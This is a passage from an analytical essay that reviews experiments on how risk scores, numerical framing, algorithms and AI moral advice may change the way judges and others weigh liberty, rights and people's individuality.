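Skill with numbers seems to protect people from misleading wording, but Chang and colleagues found no sign that it protects them from quantification fixation. In the charity experiment, people who were comfortable with numbers but scored low on the skills test showed an effect of about 42 points. People who scored high but were less comfortable with numbers showed an effect of about 20 points, which could have been chance. These subgroups were small, but training that made judges more comfortable with probabilities without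 changing how they used them might make the problem worse.

### A percentage for risk and a sentence for liberty

Suppose a judge reads in a bail file that a defendant has a 27% chance of missing his court date and would lose his job if jailed. With H (harm) at 100 and L (liberty) at 30, as before, she releases him, because the expected harm of 27 is less than 30. If she gives the job loss a fifth less weight because it appears alongside a percentage, L falls to 24 and she detains him, even though her beliefs about him are the same.

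The reduction of a fifth is invented, and the example is an inference from experiments on choices about hotels, parks and promotions. None of those experiments involved weighing a right against a risk. Chang and colleagues suggest that the effect might disappear or reverse in moral trade-offs, where people may find it distasteful to rely on numbers.

The prediction also depends on what the file quantifies. A file that described the risk as "moderate" and the defendant's loss of liberty as "45 days in jail" should make the judge more likely to release him. If scores lead judges to give liberty less weight in this way, it is because risk tools put a number on the danger a defendant poses, while the file usually describes what he would lose only in words, if it mentions it at all.

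A rights constraint may be harder for a number to weaken, because a judge who applies it does not weigh H against L. The number might still distract her from the constraint, but the experiments did not test this because they included no such rule.

### Filling in a number or making a choice

How people have to answer can also change the moral preferences they express. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine a job evaluating medical projects. In the matching task, participants filled in a missing number to make two projects equally attractive. For instance, they might say how many adults one project must treat to be as good as another that treats 100 children. Later, the same people had to choose one project from each pair they had made equal, and could flip a coin if they were indifferent.

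The first study used Swedish students, who chose at least a month after the matching task, and the second used American online workers, who chose straight after it. In the matching task, 88% of the Swedes and 95% of the Americans valued male and female patients equally. Yet when those same people had to choose between treating 100 men and treating 100 women, more than 80% in each study chose the women. Their choices revealed a preference for treating women that their commitment to equal value in the matching task could hide. The preference need not have been strong, since even a slight one can break a tie.

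The choices of participants who already valued patients unequally are better evidence that the weights changed. In the American study, 75% valued existing patients above future ones. They set the numbers so that, in their view, a project that treated fewer existing patients was exactly as good as one that treated more future patients. When they had to choose, 82% of them picked the project that treated fewer existing patients.

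Erlandsson and colleagues explain this by the prominence effect, in which the attribute that is more important and easier to justify counts for more in a choice than in a matching task. They also suggest that people filling in the blank may have started from the 100 printed beside it and adjusted too little, in which case their matching answers would have understated how much they cared about existing patients.

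These results don't contradict quantification fixation, even though the number of patients lost to attributes described in words, because the researchers never swapped the formats. Fixation is a shift in preferences between two ways of presenting the same choice, and after that shift most people can still prefer the option favored by the attribute in words. In the vote on the parks, for example, 75% preferred the high-benefit park even when efficiency was the number. The medical dilemmas do show that people facing a moral choice don't always choose the option with the largest total.

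A judge deciding on bail makes a choice, whereas Stevenson and Mayson's survey question, which asked how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a crime, is closer to a matching task. Their respondents might have weighed liberty and safety quite differently if they had been choosing whether to detain someone. If people choosing between options give more weight to the attribute that is easier to justify, a judge who expects blame when a released defendant hurts somebody could well give more weight to safety, though Erlandsson and colleagues did not study decisions of that kind.

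Matching also requires people to put both sides on one scale. One dilemma compared a treatment that had no side effects with one that carried a small risk of a harmful side effect. Someone who thinks it wrong to expose patients to that risk, however many others the treatment would save, has no number to write. The American study let participants enter a zero if they thought nothing could make the projects equal. In this dilemma, 3.9% entered a zero, compared with 13.8% in the one about existing and future patients. The Swedish questionnaire gave no such instruction, so a participant with the same conviction had to make up a number or leave the box blank.

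## Whether working with numbers makes people less attentive to others

Working with numbers might change how a judge sees the person a file describes, even if she gives every figure and sentence in it the right weight. Psychologists have proposed two ways this could happen. Doing sums might put her in a calculative mindset, a habit of treating problems as calculations that carries over from one task to the next. Or evaluating people by algorithm might encourage objectification, seeing a person as a tool or object and paying less attention to his feelings and individuality. Hardly any of the experiments on these ideas involved officials or risk scores. Most measured how much money or help people gave to someone else, so they provide evidence about people's decisions, but the reasoning behind those decisions mostly has to be inferred.

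### Arithmetic before a choice about money

Wang, Zhong and Murnighan (2014) ran five experiments in *The social and ethical consequences of a calculative mindset*. In the first, undergraduates read either a tutorial on calculating the value of investments or a short history of the industrial revolution, then played the Dictator Game, in which one player gets $10 and decides how much to give an anonymous partner. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Number Crunching May Make People More Selfish* (2014), students who had read the tutorial were more than three times as likely to keep everything. In the second experiment, participants played a modified Ultimatum Game in which they could earn more by lying to the other player. (In the standard game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and neither gets anything if the other refuses.) The calculation group lied twice as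 often as the reading group.

The investment tutorial taught some economics along with the arithmetic, and the economics alone could have had an effect. *The Rapid Evolution of Homo Economicus* (2016) reports that even brief economics lessons, randomly assigned, made people more self-interested in games of this kind. Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary maths questions from the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools. These had the same effect, but a weaker one, according to a summary on TABLE, a website about food systems. The weaker effect is the relevant one for a court, since a risk score doesn't come with a lesson in economics.

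In the final experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether calculating made people more self-interested by increasing their utilitarian judgements, which favour the best total outcome, and by dampening their emotional reactions. They concluded that both changes partially explained the effect. The increase in utilitarian judgements could reflect a move towards efficiency reasoning, but as with the bomb and paint dilemmas, it could also mean only that harming someone bothered participants less. The second explanation fits better with the dampened emotion and the selfish choices in the games. Because the researchers assigned only the calculation task at random, some other change in the participants could have produced all of these results.

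Some participants in that experiment first chose from a set of family photographs, a task meant to bring communal values to mind. Those who then did calculations still kept more money than the control group. Participants who saw the photographs acted slightly less selfishly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's published highlights nevertheless present a simple social prompt as a way to limit the effects. On this evidence, adding a family photograph to a defendant's file would do little to counter the effects of working with numbers.

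### Selfishness is not efficiency

Keeping all $10 is selfish, but it doesn't increase the total, which is $10 however the player divides it. If a dollar matters a little less to someone who already has several, an even split probably does the most good. Someone reasoning impartially about efficiency would therefore have little reason to keep everything.

Researchers can separate the two motives by changing the price of giving. The prices below are invented, and "efficiency" here means the largest total payout.

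| Player's aim | Partner gets $1 per dollar given | Partner gets $3 per dollar given | Partner gets $0.50 per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most for oneself | Gives nothing | Gives nothing | Gives nothing |
| Largest total | Any split will do | Gives all $10 | Gives nothing |
| Equal shares | Gives $5 | Gives $2.50 | Gives $6.67 |

*Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2009) reports games of this type played by students at Yale Law School, which assigns first-term students to instructors at random. Students whose instructors stressed traditional economic ideas put more emphasis on efficiency than students whose instructors stressed ideas from the humanities. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be explained by efficiency-minded students picking like-minded teachers. The players knew what each dollar would be worth to the other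 person, so the result is evidence about decision weights, and it concerns people training to be lawyers. But those students had spent a term hearing economic arguments, so the result may not apply to a judge who only reads a score, such as 4 out of 6.

A judge makes no money by detaining a defendant, so the selfishness in Wang and colleagues' games has no exact counterpart in court. The nearest equivalents would be avoiding blame or finishing the day's cases early. A judge who did more of either would be failing by the standards of both efficiency and rights.

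The lying result is somewhat closer to the worry about scores. Participants who lied disregarded, for their own gain, the honesty they owed the other player. If calculation did make people more willing to do this, it could weaken rights-based reasoning without putting efficiency reasoning in its place.

### One hungry child and millions of others

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, studied analytic thinking and charity. They paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 for a survey about technology, then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her picture. Others read statistics, such as that food shortages in Malawi affected more than three million children. Those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics gave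 $1.17. Psychologists call this gap the identifiable victim effect.

Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave Rokia only $1.36, and gave $1.26 in response to the statistics, about the same as before. The lesson made people more consistent only by making them less generous to Rokia. Someone reasoning about efficiency would presumably have given more in both cases, because a dollar does far more for a starving child than for an American student.

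The lesson had no detectable effect on how upset, sympathetic or morally responsible people said they felt, but it may have reduced how much those feelings influenced their donations. Among people who read about Rokia without the lesson, the correlation between feelings and donations was 0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other three groups. Each group had only about 30 people, though, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

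In the experiment most like those of Wang and colleagues, 165 people answered one of two sets of questions before the appeal. One set required calculations, such as how many feet an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. The other was about feelings, such as one word for what people felt when they heard "baby". After the feelings questions, people gave Rokia an average of $2.34. The averages in the other three groups were between $1.19 and $1.54, and the type of question had no detectable effect on donations from people shown the figures.

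No group answered neutral questions, so the experiment can't show whether the calculations lowered donations to Rokia or the feelings questions raised them. In two of the other experiments, people who had answered neither set of questions gave her $2.83 and $2.38. Those amounts suggest that the $2.34 given after the feelings questions was about normal and that the calculations lowered donations, though the comparison is between different samples.

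Later attempts to replicate this line of research have not succeeded. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in its catalogue of replications, lists one attempt, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found no identifiable victim effect. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,003 American online workers to repeat a related experiment by Kogut and Ritov. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* classes that attempt as a failure too, because people were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one. These results concern the basic effect, not the calculation questions, but if people don't give more to Rokia in the first place, there is no extra giving for the calculation questions to reduce.

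FORRT's *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*, which covers the journal that published both papers, lists 16 studies that other researchers have tried to repeat. Wang and colleagues' paper on the calculative mindset is not among them. Three of the 16, on cheating and other unethical behaviour, failed to replicate, while a study of whether people associate hierarchy with corruption did replicate. Researchers may prefer to retest findings they already doubt, so those failures are weak evidence of how often such work fails in general. They are still a reason not to rely on the threefold difference in the Dictator Game until someone replicates it.

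Defendants also differ from Rokia in the emotions they arouse. Small and Loewenstein found in earlier work that people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones, and that this anger helped to explain why they punished them more. If arithmetic does dampen emotion, it might therefore help a defendant whose file describes an ugly crime. Small and colleagues suggest that deliberation could increase generosity where sympathy is weak. They cite an experiment on subsidies for AIDS drugs in which some participants had to do a distracting task. Distracted liberals gave less help to patients who were to blame for their illness than to other patients, but undistracted liberals treated the two groups alike. Conservatives helped the blameworthy patients less with or without the task.

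### When a decision becomes a business matter

Numbers might also change what kind of decision people think they are making. A small fine, for example, can make breaking an agreement look like something they can pay for. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, studied dilemmas in which people could cooperate or act in their own interest. They found less cooperation under weak penalties than under none. Their second study suggested that this was because the penalties led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

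Tenbrunsel later said that more than 94% of people behaved ethically when they saw a decision as an ethical one, compared with about 44% of those who saw the same decision as a business one. The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011) quotes these figures in a discussion of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers had wanted to postpone the launch, but managers approved it after their firm asked them for a "management decision".

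People who already intend to behave badly may prefer to think of the matter as business, so the gap alone does not show that the frame caused the behaviour. Other experiments deal with this problem. Belmi and Schroeder (2020), in *Human “Resources”?*, describe a classic study in which students were more likely to betray a partner when researchers called the game the "Wall Street game" rather than the "Community game". Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2022), in *It's Just Business*, showed that a business frame causes more misrepresentation than an ethical one. The two frames also differed in how much people used cost-benefit analysis and how much concern they had for others. Changing those ways of thinking directly made misrepresentation more or less common.

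These experiments come close to showing a change in moral frame, because people given the same choice took different considerations into account. But none of them used a risk score to produce the change. Legal rules and a professional duty to the defendant also give a courtroom a strong frame of its own, which a laboratory game lacks.

Belmi and Pfeffer (2015), in *How “Organization” Can Weaken the Norm of Reciprocity*, studied the obligation to return a favour, which is closer to an entitlement. In five experiments they compared how people responded to a favour in an organisation and in private life. People felt less obliged to return the favour in the organisation, where they were more inclined to consider how useful the other person would be in future. A debt of gratitude depends on what has already happened, as Dev's right to return to his flat did. A risk assessment only predicts what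 a person will do next, and someone concerned only with that prediction has no reason to look for such a debt.

The resemblance is suggestive, but Belmi and Pfeffer varied the setting rather than the information people received. Part of the effect arose because people in organisations were less likely to believe that the favour was sincere, which has nothing to do with calculation. A judge also has a formal duty to consider the defendant's rights, whereas no rule requires an employee to return a favour.

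### Prices that people refuse to consider

Research on taboo trade-offs suggests the opposite. A taboo trade-off weighs money against something people regard as beyond price. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that such trade-offs provoked moral outrage and a wish to reaffirm the threatened value. In one of their stories, a hospital administrator must decide whether to spend a large sum to save a child's life. If judges react the same way, a number that put a price on a defendant's liberty should make them more protective of it.

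But risk scores don't openly put a price on liberty. A judge sees the chance of a missed court date but no figure for what a month of freedom is worth, so she can make the trade-off without seeing both sides in the same units. If a screen valued a defendant's liberty at $4,000, many judges would probably object. The rule that compares p × H with L also needs a value for liberty, but a court can leave that value implicit in the cut-off between a 4 and a 5. At Fort McDowell, by contrast, the planners made an explicit offer for the land, which the Yavapai could refuse.

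Tetlock and colleagues also studied "forbidden base rates", statistics about groups that people think it is wrong to apply to individuals. The participants most committed to racial equality were the least willing to use statistics linked to race, and the angriest at people who did. A judge with the same commitment might reject a score that she suspected of reflecting a defendant's race, even if she believed it was accurate. She would then be thinking about the defendant's rights because of the score. This reaction may weaken with familiarity, though, and a judge who sees several scores every morning has more chance to get used to them than a participant who reads one story.

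### Treating people as interchangeable

People can objectify others without doing any arithmetic. Belmi and Schroeder use the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of seven features of objectification: using people as instruments, treating them as property, treating them as interchangeable, and disregarding their ability to act, their feelings, their freedom to choose or their physical well-being. A risk score most obviously encourages people to treat defendants as interchangeable, since two men with a score of 4 look the same on the screen. It has less to do with using defendants as instruments, because a judge usually wants a defendant only to obey the law and come back to court.

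Belmi and Schroeder ran seven studies with 2,712 participants. In one, participants objectified the same individuals more when pictures showed them at work, such as in an office, than when pictures showed them elsewhere, such as in a coffee shop. In others, working adults reported on their interactions during daily life, and they objectified people more when the interactions were related to work. The researchers attributed this to people at work thinking more about what they stand to gain or lose from dealing with one another. When they nudged participants to think less calculatively and strategically, the participants objectified others less in work settings.

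That experiment connects objectification with the calculative mindset, but Belmi and Schroeder use "calculative" to cover more than working with numbers. An employee who wonders whether lunch with a colleague is worth the time is thinking calculatively in their sense, even if he does no arithmetic. The studies also compared work with other settings, whereas a judge is at work whether or not she has a score. If her job already encourages her to see defendants as cases, the score may not add much to that tendency.

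*Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2023) reports five preregistered studies, with 3,153 participants, of people whom algorithms evaluate. Employees managed by algorithms were less motivated to help others than employees managed by humans. The researchers attributed this to employees objectifying other people more.

In one test described in TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), researchers worked with a German van-rental company to hire about 1,000 online gig workers to write advertising slogans. An algorithm guided and evaluated one randomly chosen group, and a person did the same for the other. When the researchers later asked the workers for advice to pass on to others, those under the algorithm offered roughly 20% less, and their advice was of lower quality. The two groups'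 slogans did not differ significantly in quality, so the algorithm seems to have made workers less helpful without making them worse at the job.

In another study, participants read about a workplace where a manager either worked alone or used an algorithm. Using the algorithm to evaluate performance reduced people's willingness to help, but using it for scheduling and planning did not. Both tasks turn workers into data, but only evaluation judges them, which may explain the difference. The effect occurred even though a human manager was involved, as in courts that give a judge a score and leave the decision to her.

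In these studies, however, the workers were the ones being evaluated, and they objectified others like themselves. If the findings carried over directly to a jail, defendants with risk scores would help one another less. Granulo and colleagues did not test whether managers who use an algorithm start to see workers as objects, which is the counterpart of the worry about judges. The slogan experiment also compared two evaluators, not two formats, so the results may depend on what people expect of algorithms rather than on numbers.

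Demoulin and Stinglhamber's *Backfire Effects of Performance Quantification on Stress and Disidentification* describes a case study by McCabe (2016) of people who use numbers about others, in this case strategists at a British bank. He concluded that strategists who thought about front-line employees in numerical terms did not see them as human beings, and failed to show them the compassion that people usually deserve. The study is relevant to judges because they too would be using numbers about other people. But it covered only one bank, and strategists rarely have much contact with front-line staff, so distance could explain the lack of compassion as well as numbers could. That kind of work probably also attracts some unsympathetic people.

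### How people feel when somebody scores them

People often dislike being scored. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon report four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and another with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants judged personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them than when a human made the same decisions. They thought the algorithm reduced people's qualities to numbers and ignored the context, so they assumed it had worked from less accurate information.

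A defendant's conviction that he is only a number to the judge is mainly a belief about what information the procedure uses, and it may be wrong. The judge may see his score and still know all about his circumstances and give them full weight. She may also stop paying attention to a defendant who never learns that he has a score.

Demoulin and Stinglhamber surveyed three samples, of 204, 300 and 297 people, covering organisations, sport and social networks. They asked people how much others measured their performance and whether they felt treated like objects or robots. In all three samples, people who reported being measured more also tended to report feeling more dehumanised. Those who felt more dehumanised tended to report more stress and to distance themselves from the activity. The researchers expected competitive people to mind being measured less and tender-minded people to mind it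 more, but these effects were absent or inconsistent.

These correlations cannot show that measurement caused the feeling. An employer who cares little about the staff might both measure them closely and treat them badly, and employees who feel badly treated may notice the measurement more. Experiments on workers under AI management have not settled the question either. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) calls the earlier experimental evidence contradictory and found no loss of motivation.

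The feelings of people who are scored matter for their own sake, and they could also affect a case indirectly. A defendant who thinks the judge has already reduced him to a number might not bother to explain why he missed his last court date, which would give the judge less reason to look beyond the score. None of these studies followed a case that far, and none shows that the judge's own moral frame changed.

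### A judge who reads a score and calculates nothing

Participants in the experiments on the calculative mindset did calculations, or a tutorial on them, before they decided anything. A judge who reads that a defendant has a missed-court score of 5 doesn't calculate anything, because another person or a computer has already added up the points. If the mindset comes from doing calculations, the people most at risk are those who fill in the forms, such as court staff or the homelessness workers who score their own clients. The judge would be at risk mainly if she tried to compare p × H with L herself.

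The best evidence that merely reading numbers can make people less attentive to others comes from another experiment by Small and colleagues. Participants who read Rokia's story with famine statistics beside it gave $1.43, compared with $2.38 from those who read her story alone. Nobody asked them to calculate anything. But the statistics described millions of other people in need, and Small and colleagues could not rule out in that experiment that this made helping one child seem futile. A risk score describes the defendant himself and doesn't make releasing him seem futile. The later failures to find an identifiable victim effect weaken this evidence further.

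Objectification could affect such a judge more easily, because she would only have to look at the score and pay less attention to the man. How much a score could change would then depend on what else she knows about him. The Utah judges decided from a short file without a hearing, so they had little sense of the defendant as an individual for a score to weaken. A score could weaken that sense more in a judge who holds a hearing, although seeing the defendant in person might also help her keep it. In Granulo and colleagues' survey of transport and logistics workers, regular social contact among workers protected against the effect of algorithmic management. A hearing is much more formal than that contact and may not offer the same protection.

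The two explanations also predict different things. If calculation is the problem, giving a judge a finished score should do less harm than asking her to add up the points herself, but it could do just as much harm if the problem is objectification. In that case, a judge who sees the score should also remember less about the defendant's circumstances, even when she makes the same decision she would have made without it.

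## Whether the machine source matters apart from the number

A judge might read in a case file that a defendant has a 27% chance of missing court. The figure could be a model's output or the estimate of a pretrial officer who interviewed him. The judge may react differently to the same number if she knows a machine produced it. The experiments on hotels and parks varied the format of the information but not its source, so they can't show whether the source has an effect of its own.

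### What people expect of an algorithm

People expect algorithms to focus on data and measurable outcomes more than humans do. Dietvorst and Bartels, in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (2022), asked 707 online workers about seven decisions a health insurer makes, such as what to charge a customer or whether to cover a prescribed medicine. Participants rated how likely a human employee and an algorithm each were to weigh only measurable costs and benefits, to maximise concrete outcomes regardless of anything else, and to consider data alone. They rated the algorithm 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap was similar for all seven decisions.

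Dietvorst and Bartels call this way of deciding "maximisation" and compare it to consequentialism, the theory that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. It differs slightly from efficiency reasoning, because an insurer's algorithm may maximise profit rather than the total good. Someone who objects may therefore dislike the goal rather than maximising itself.

In their second study, 706 people rated how likely they would be to leave an insurer that started using an algorithm for one of its decisions. On a scale from 1 (would not switch) to 5 (would switch), the average was 1.81 for choosing who gets advertisements and 3.38 for deciding whether to cover a prescription. People were most likely to say they would leave over the decisions where they found maximisation least acceptable. Doubts about accuracy don't fully explain such objections. In two further studies, participants read that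 a person and an algorithm were equally accurate, and their preference still shifted towards the person when a decision involved their moral convictions.

The fourth study came closest to separating the effect of using an algorithm from the effect of maximising measurable outcomes. In it, 1,605 people imagined that a new employee or a new algorithm would take over the prescription decisions. Half also read that the company would train the new employee or algorithm to maximise measurable outcomes. The figures are average intentions to switch insurer.

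| New decision-maker | No mention of maximising | Company trains it to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The algorithm's disadvantage was 0.81 points when nobody mentioned maximising and 0.42 when both the algorithm and the human would maximise. About half of the objection to the algorithm therefore seems to come from how people assume it decides. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest the rest may remain because people think even a trained employee would notice when a decision broke a moral rule.

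These participants imagined themselves as customers, so their position was closer to a defendant's than a judge's. They reported their beliefs about a decision-maker and whether they would tolerate it, but did not decide anyone's case.

### Moral advice from a machine

An AI adviser is closer to a risk assessment, because the human still decides. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find a group in hiding. They then read a recommendation from either a human expert or an AI, with the same short justification. Participants trusted the AI less than the human expert, were less willing to rely on it again, and put more blame on anyone who followed its advice.

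In the second study, 1,030 people also said how much the advice surprised them, and their answers showed that they expected more utilitarian advice from an AI and more duty-based advice from a human. Across the dilemmas, they trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or AI. But after Myers and Everett took account of whether participants agreed with the advice, human advisers lost more trust than the AI did for recommending that someone be harmed for the greater good. Perhaps people hold such advice against an AI less because they expect it. If judges react in the same way, they might see a pretrial officer who argued for jailing someone for the public's benefit as callous, but see similar advice from a tool as normal.

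Participants gave their own view of each dilemma before they saw the advice, and the researchers did not ask for it again. The results therefore show how much participants trusted the advisers, but not whether the advice changed anyone's moral judgement.

### Two opposite predictions

If a judge expects machines to add up outcomes, a model's score might cue her to do the same. She would then compare p × H with L and might overlook any legal bar to detention. The same expectation could instead make her more alert to what the score leaves out. She might reason that the tool uses only nine facts about the defendant's age, charge and record, and that she must consider what he is owed. Both predictions start from the same belief about machines, so evidence that people hold this belief doesn't show which prediction is right.

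Research on job applicants by Jonas Görgen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse offers some support for the idea that a machine source acts as a cue. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, people who thought an AI was assessing them emphasised their analytical side and played down intuition and emotion, because they believed that AI favours analytical traits. But judges, unlike applicants, have no reason to impress a risk tool. Applicants can also change how they present themselves without changing what they value.

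An experiment on loans fits better with the idea of alertness. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed 179 people ten loan applicants, each with a predicted chance of repayment, and then revealed whether the applicant had repaid. Some participants read that the predictions came from a "credit analyst" and others that they came from a "statistical model". The predictions were identical, and four of the ten wrongly gave a low chance to someone who repaid. People judged the model less accurate, less fair and less understandable than the analyst. When all four of the analyst's errors fell on women, people rated the analyst similarly to a model whose errors fell equally on men and women.

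That experiment kept the number fixed and changed only its source. But participants did not decide who got a loan, so the experiment can't show whether their suspicion would have made them think harder about what an applicant was owed. A judge who distrusts a model might just move her estimate of p back towards her own first guess, which would change her beliefs but not her moral frame.

The source may also make no difference to what people do. *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* describes experiments in which people received predictions about teachers' performance. They followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, and whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not find this bias. It took place soon after the childcare benefits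 scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials were more alert because of the scandal, not because the advice was labelled as machine-produced.

### The same moral advice under two names

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of sources on a moral question. Each of its 1,269 participants read advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. The advice came with or without an argument and was attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The table gives the percentage who then said that pushing him was right.

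| Source and form of the advice | Advice to push | Advice not to push | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78 | 19 | 59 |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77 | 23 | 54 |

People who thought the advice came from ChatGPT accepted pushing the stranger about as often as those who thought it came from a moral adviser. Averaged over the four kinds of advice, the rates were 49.3% and 47.5%, and the researchers found no significant differences between the sources. If the name of a machine cued efficiency reasoning, the ChatGPT group should have accepted pushing noticeably more often. People's answers depended instead on which way the advice pointed. Advice to respect the stranger's life also influenced people under ChatGPT's name, so a machine can apparently lead people to protect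 rights as well as to save the most lives.

Adding arguments did not make the advice more influential. People who followed ChatGPT's advice gave it less moral authority than others gave the adviser, but they rated the same advice as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues think that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma and justify their answer afterwards. The arguments dated from December 2022, and current models may argue more persuasively. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it is unclear whether advice to push or advice not to push had the stronger effect.

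### Bare answers and answers with reasons

A smaller experiment, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), found that reasons matter a great deal. It adapted Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, in which people go along with a group's wrong answers. In the experiment, 165 people in Russia judged 18 moral dilemmas, most of them about letting one person die to save five. Before judging 12 of the dilemmas, three groups heard answers that went against common moral views. One group heard them from six actors on a video call, another from a robotic voice they believed was an AI, and a third from the same kind of voice, which added a sentence or two about an ethical principle. A control group heard no answers.

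Lower numbers on the researchers' index mean more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the six people, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. Participants conformed less to the AI without reasons than to the six people, by 0.83 standard deviations, and less than to the AI with reasons, by 0.80, both large effects. The difference of 0.22 standard deviations between the six people and the AI with reasons could be chance, but each group had only about 40 participants, so a real difference of that size would have been easy to miss.

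The human majority and the AI also seem to have influenced people differently. Each participant answered aloud and then filled in a private form. In the group with the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons and 0.8% in the group that heard the AI without reasons. Many people apparently only pretended to agree with the majority, while those who went along with the AI's reasons seem to have been sincere.

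Comments from interviews after the experiment seem to fit both predictions. One participant who heard the AI's answers without reasons described a "soulless machine" that calculates how many people to save, disregarding that the one person was innocent and had a right to live. Another, who heard reasons, had considered an act categorically wrong until the AI added that the situation was ambiguous and that saving the five could be right. That sounds like someone replacing a moral constraint with a comparison of outcomes, although the researchers offer the interviews only as illustrations.

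The experiment compared one machine with six people, but a single person's answer without reasons might have had as little influence as the machine's. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the AI's advice. It describes the scripted answers as based on duties, but one of its sample justifications favours saving more lives, and according to its discussion, the AI's reasons made people more utilitarian. The results therefore show that reasons can change moral judgements, but not in which direction.

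These results are hard to reconcile with those of Krügel and colleagues, who found that advice without a reason was just as powerful as advice with one. Their participants read one piece of advice on one dilemma. The Russian participants heard strange answers repeatedly, and several concluded that the AI had not been fully trained. Giving a reason may have kept the AI credible when a run of odd answers would otherwise have discredited it. The larger, preregistered experiment deserves more weight on whether advice without a reason can work at all.

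A risk score answers a factual question, so a judge can accept a 5 without thinking that a machine has any moral authority. Judges may therefore use scores more than the Russian results might suggest, even though a score comes with no moral argument. The robotic voice is more like the printed recommendation of cash bail than like the score. Tools that list the facts behind a score don't supply a moral argument either. Two missed court dates can explain a score of 5 but not why a 5 justifies jail. The judge may supply that argument herself, and people tend to find their own arguments convincing.

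A language model's paragraph about protecting the public or about the presumption of innocence would be much closer to what moved the Russian participants.

### Handing over the decision

People who object to algorithms when they are customers may welcome them when they have to make the decision themselves. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments in which 5,639 participants faced a choice between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and donating $7 for vitamin A for seven children. The net was the default. When the stakes were real, the researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants in some groups could hand the decision to an AI, and those in others could hand it to another participant. Anyone who did so would never learn which donation was made.

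In the first experiment, with 800 mostly student participants, 17% handed the decision to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In the second, with samples chosen to represent the German and American populations, 27.8% handed it to the AI and 18.3% to the other person.

In the first experiment, 68 participants delegated to the AI and 27 delegated to a person. When explaining why, similar numbers mentioned wanting to hand over responsibility, 13 for the AI and 12 for the person. But 30 of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, compared with only one of those who delegated to a person. The AI appears to have attracted the extra participants because they believed in its judgement.

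Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief is partly an excuse. In their second experiment, some participants made a real decision and others a hypothetical one. Real stakes raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, but lowered delegation to a human from 20.7% to 15.9%. Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its ability to make such decisions higher when the stakes were real (2.81 out of 5) than when they were hypothetical (2.63). Participants who could delegate only to a human rated AI the same either way. The researchers had told participants nothing about how good the AI was, so people were free to believe whatever made delegating easier to justify. But the shift in ratings was small, and it might also have occurred because people took a real decision more seriously and thought harder about what a computer could do well.

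Shifting responsibility is different from changing a moral frame. A participant who lets the AI choose the donation may think the same about one child and seven children as she did before, but prefer not to make the choice herself. If the AI were unavailable, she might choose the same donation as always. A change of frame would affect how she reached her decision even without the AI. Similarly, a judge who uses a recommendation to deflect blame may still believe that the defendant is owed his release.

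Someone who regularly lets a machine settle hard cases gets less practice at asking what people are owed, and may eventually stop noticing when the question arises. Hüholt and Szech observed only one decision per person, so they could not test this. Their participants also gave up the decision completely, whereas a judge keeps the authority to decide and must sign the order.

### Scores and arguments from language models

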